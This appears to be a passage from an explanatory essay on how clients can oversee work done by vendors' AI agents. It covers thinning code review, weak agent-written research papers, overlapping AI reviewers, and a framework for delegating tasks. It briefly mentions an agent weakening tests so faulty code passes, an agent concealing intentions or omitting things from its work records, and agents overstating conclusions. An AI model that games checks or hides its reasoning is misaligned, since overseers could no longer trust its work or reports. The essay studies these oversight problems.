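The company that sells an AI agent often didn't make the model it runs on. Suppose a customer pays a payroll vendor $100,000 a year, and the vendor spends $5,000 of this on another company's model. If the customer leaves because the agent did bad work, the vendor loses $100,000 in annual revenue, so it has a strong reason to want the model repaired, but it has to rely on the developer to do it. The developer loses only $5,000 and will hardly notice unless the same fault drives away many other customers.

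Clients also valued long relationships because a familiar vendor would question a doubtful request. A programmer who has worked for a client for years might ask whether a new overtime rule covers trainees. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to carry out any instruction that does not clearly break their safety rules. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. Otherwise, when work passes through several agents, a small misunderstanding can pass from the first to the last. Someone would also need to record what the programmer learned over the years and give the agent that record with each job.

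Reputation could in one respect be a better guide to agents than to human firms. A client that hires a consulting firm because it did well elsewhere may get a different team, but thousands of clients can use identical copies of an agent. A fault that one client finds is therefore likely to affect the others, who can learn from it if clients share their findings, at least until the agent is updated.

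### Whether reviewers can keep up

An in-house review team can judge a vendor's work only if the team has time to read it. He and colleagues studied a company where AI sped up the writing of code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

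| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month, and by then the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

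These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was also growing. If the company used to handle 100 a day, 11 of them without human review, then at the new rates it would handle 310, about 99 of them without human review.

Reviewers apparently just had too much to read, and do not seem to have been careless about AI code in particular. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments.

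The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out other drawbacks.

Before developers revert a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate therefore misses faults that nobody has found and faults that a developer repairs in a new pull request. Tax rules scattered through sixty files would not lead to a revert either, because the payroll is correct until the law changes. The rate could even fall because people were reading less of the code. It also depends on the number of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but the revert rate fell because pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

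Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The study by He and colleagues had no records of the problems behind these fixes, so it could not show whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, however, the developer who made it was about as likely to start a new feature in the same part of the code as to fix a bug. This is weak evidence against a large increase in new faults.

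The reviewers in this study were the authors' colleagues. A client's reviewers would probably know an outside vendor's code less well and find it harder to keep up.

Studies of code on the development site GitHub and in open-source projects also find less review of AI work, but the pattern is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in projects that were active throughout. Their rate was only about 50 percent before they had agents, however, so agents explain only part of their low rate. *On Autopilot?*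 (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI received no explicit review before open-source projects closed them.

Some projects seem to review riskier changes more often. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some work unread skipped review for 25 percent of agents' bug fixes and 69 percent of their changes to tests. This resembles the risk-based monitoring of clinical trials, but skipping review of tests is questionable because an agent that can weaken a test unnoticed can make faulty code pass it.

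Reviewing research takes more than reading code. Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers who wrote two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, an agent got the research question, six days, a budget for model use and access to powerful computers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper. The two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both scores meant rejection.

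The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. One agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result, so a client that checked only whether the code ran and produced the reported numbers might have accepted both papers.

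The study covered only two papers because checking each one took days of work and an expert on that exact question. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions in their own way and were coauthors of the study, so they may have been hard to please. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models, which may do better but would not necessarily reduce the work of checking.

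### Checks that agents make cheap

The client of an AI agent can get a nearly complete record of how the agent did the work. Kirgis and colleagues could see from the logs that both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. Such a record is less useful if the agent has learned to leave things out of it. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training the model against its written reasoning, because such training could lead it to conceal its intentions.

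The chain can also have an agent calculate the same payslip several times and ask a clerk to check it if the amounts differ. Identical amounts are less informative, because the agent may make the same mistake every time. Mixing in old rosters with known answers can reveal such mistakes and give the chain a running estimate of the error rate.

A company could also give the whole job to two agents from different vendors and check only the payslips on which they disagree. If each agent gets 2 percent of 10,000 payslips wrong and their errors are independent, exactly one will be wrong on about 392 payslips and both will be wrong on about 4. The clerks then have about 400 payslips to check instead of 10,000, and they will miss an error only if both agents produce the same wrong amount. A second agent may add little to the cost, whereas hiring a second human firm to run the entire payroll would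 roughly double it.

AI reviewers are cheap enough for a client to use several, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 10 percent of them. The first reviewer leaves 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, it finds 90 of those, leaving 10, or 1 percent of the original faults. If both reviewers miss the same faults, all 100 remain.

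Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of faults that no reviewer can see, and *q* the chance that a reviewer misses any other fault. With *n* reviewers,

share of faults that escape = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ

Every reviewer in the table still misses 10 percent when working alone.

| Faults that no reviewer can see | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
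| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 4% | 10% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If every reviewer misses the same 4 percent of faults, a second reviewer helps a lot, but the next three hardly help at all. Adding someone who misses different faults, such as an experienced payroll clerk, would help more than adding those three.

Using models from different developers may not be enough to get such a reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the agents made nearly all the same kinds of mistakes, though they were doing research rather than reviewing it. The AI reviewers in that study did differ, with one much more lenient than the rest.

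A client can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting known faults. If the client plants 200 faults and each reviewer misses 20, independent reviewers would share about 2 misses. If they share 15, the second reviewer adds much less than its own score suggests.

### Buying expertise without having any

Adding reviewers is of limited use to a client that cannot tell which of them is right. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He is writing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but most of the argument applies to other expert work.

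Wentworth describes a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot get the client to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that a client who knows too little about the work will ask for the wrong thing and have trouble telling a real expert from a confident impostor, because that takes some expertise. The client may not notice when the work turns out badly, and so cannot improve by trying again. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, he concludes that money cannot buy expertise if the buyer cannot distinguish it from noise.

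He thinks the best remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and that even partial knowledge helps. The FBI's experience with the Virtual Case File supports this view, since hired engineers quickly found design flaws that the bureau's managers had missed.

The main reply is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, concedes that people would struggle to find every subtle bug in a large program that an AI wrote. But he says they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out. A review published with Wentworth's post adds that people can understand many ideas they could not have invented, but still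 recommends moving slowly and guarding against an AI that deceives its client.

Wentworth thinks easy checking is less common than this suggests. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are probably worse than they should be in ways he never noticed when buying them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers do not notice. A comment under that post describes a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. The client wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes, but stating this precisely enough for a computer to prove it could take as much work as writing the code. Another comment points out that people who do a job themselves can keep to methods they understand, whereas a reviewer has to cope with whatever methods the vendor chose.

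Both sides can be right about different parts of the same job. Anyone who knows the pay rules can check a payslip, but only an engineer can judge whether the tax rules are in a sensible place in the code. So the disagreement is largely about whether clients can check what matters most to them.

Leike's method makes more warnings checkable, but someone still has to decide which ones are important. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at this step. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later considered fatal, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. A client with no expertise could easily do the same. Both agents' papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

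*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some grounds for optimism. The difficulty of checking AI work holds back many valuable uses of AI, so companies will probably put a lot of effort into overcoming it. But methods that are good enough for other fields may be inadequate for alignment research, where a mistake could do more harm.

### Matching supervision to the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose choosing how much supervision each task gets. They define *intelligent delegation* as a series of decisions that hand over authority and responsibility along with the work, set clear limits and establish trust between the parties. Their framework covers delegation from people to agents, between agents, and from agents to people.

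Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect decisions about delegating it. Two are especially useful for the retail chain: how easily the result can be checked and whether it can be undone. An agent could draft answers to employees' questions by itself, because a clerk can read a draft and throw it away. It could also calculate everyone's pay, but a person should release the payments, since wages are hard to get back. Closing a shop is hard to reverse, and nobody can easily check whether it was the right choice. Tomašev and colleagues would give such work only to someone the client has good reason to trust, or supervise it closely at considerable expense. They note that the cost of supervision could make a person cheaper than an agent for some critical tasks.

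The framework also lets supervision change over time. Fixed checkpoints may be enough for stable work, while uncertain work needs a way to bring in a person when something unexpected happens. Trust should match the agent's actual ability, which is difficult because current models are often confident when they are wrong.

This is a proposal for designing future systems, not a report on companies that have tried it. Tomašev and colleagues say that someone still needs to establish how many agents one expert can supervise without getting too tired or making too many errors. It is also unclear whether agents can reliably tell an ambiguous request from a routine one, or whether they would ask so often that people stopped reading the questions. One discouraging hint is that reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied handled a doubled load mainly by approving more code without comment.

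A client could find out by experiment how many agents one reviewer can check. It could give a reviewer the output of five agents in some weeks and ten in others, chosen at random, and plant 20 faults each time. If the reviewer typically finds 18 faults with five agents but only 11 with ten, the client should hire another reviewer before it adds more agents.
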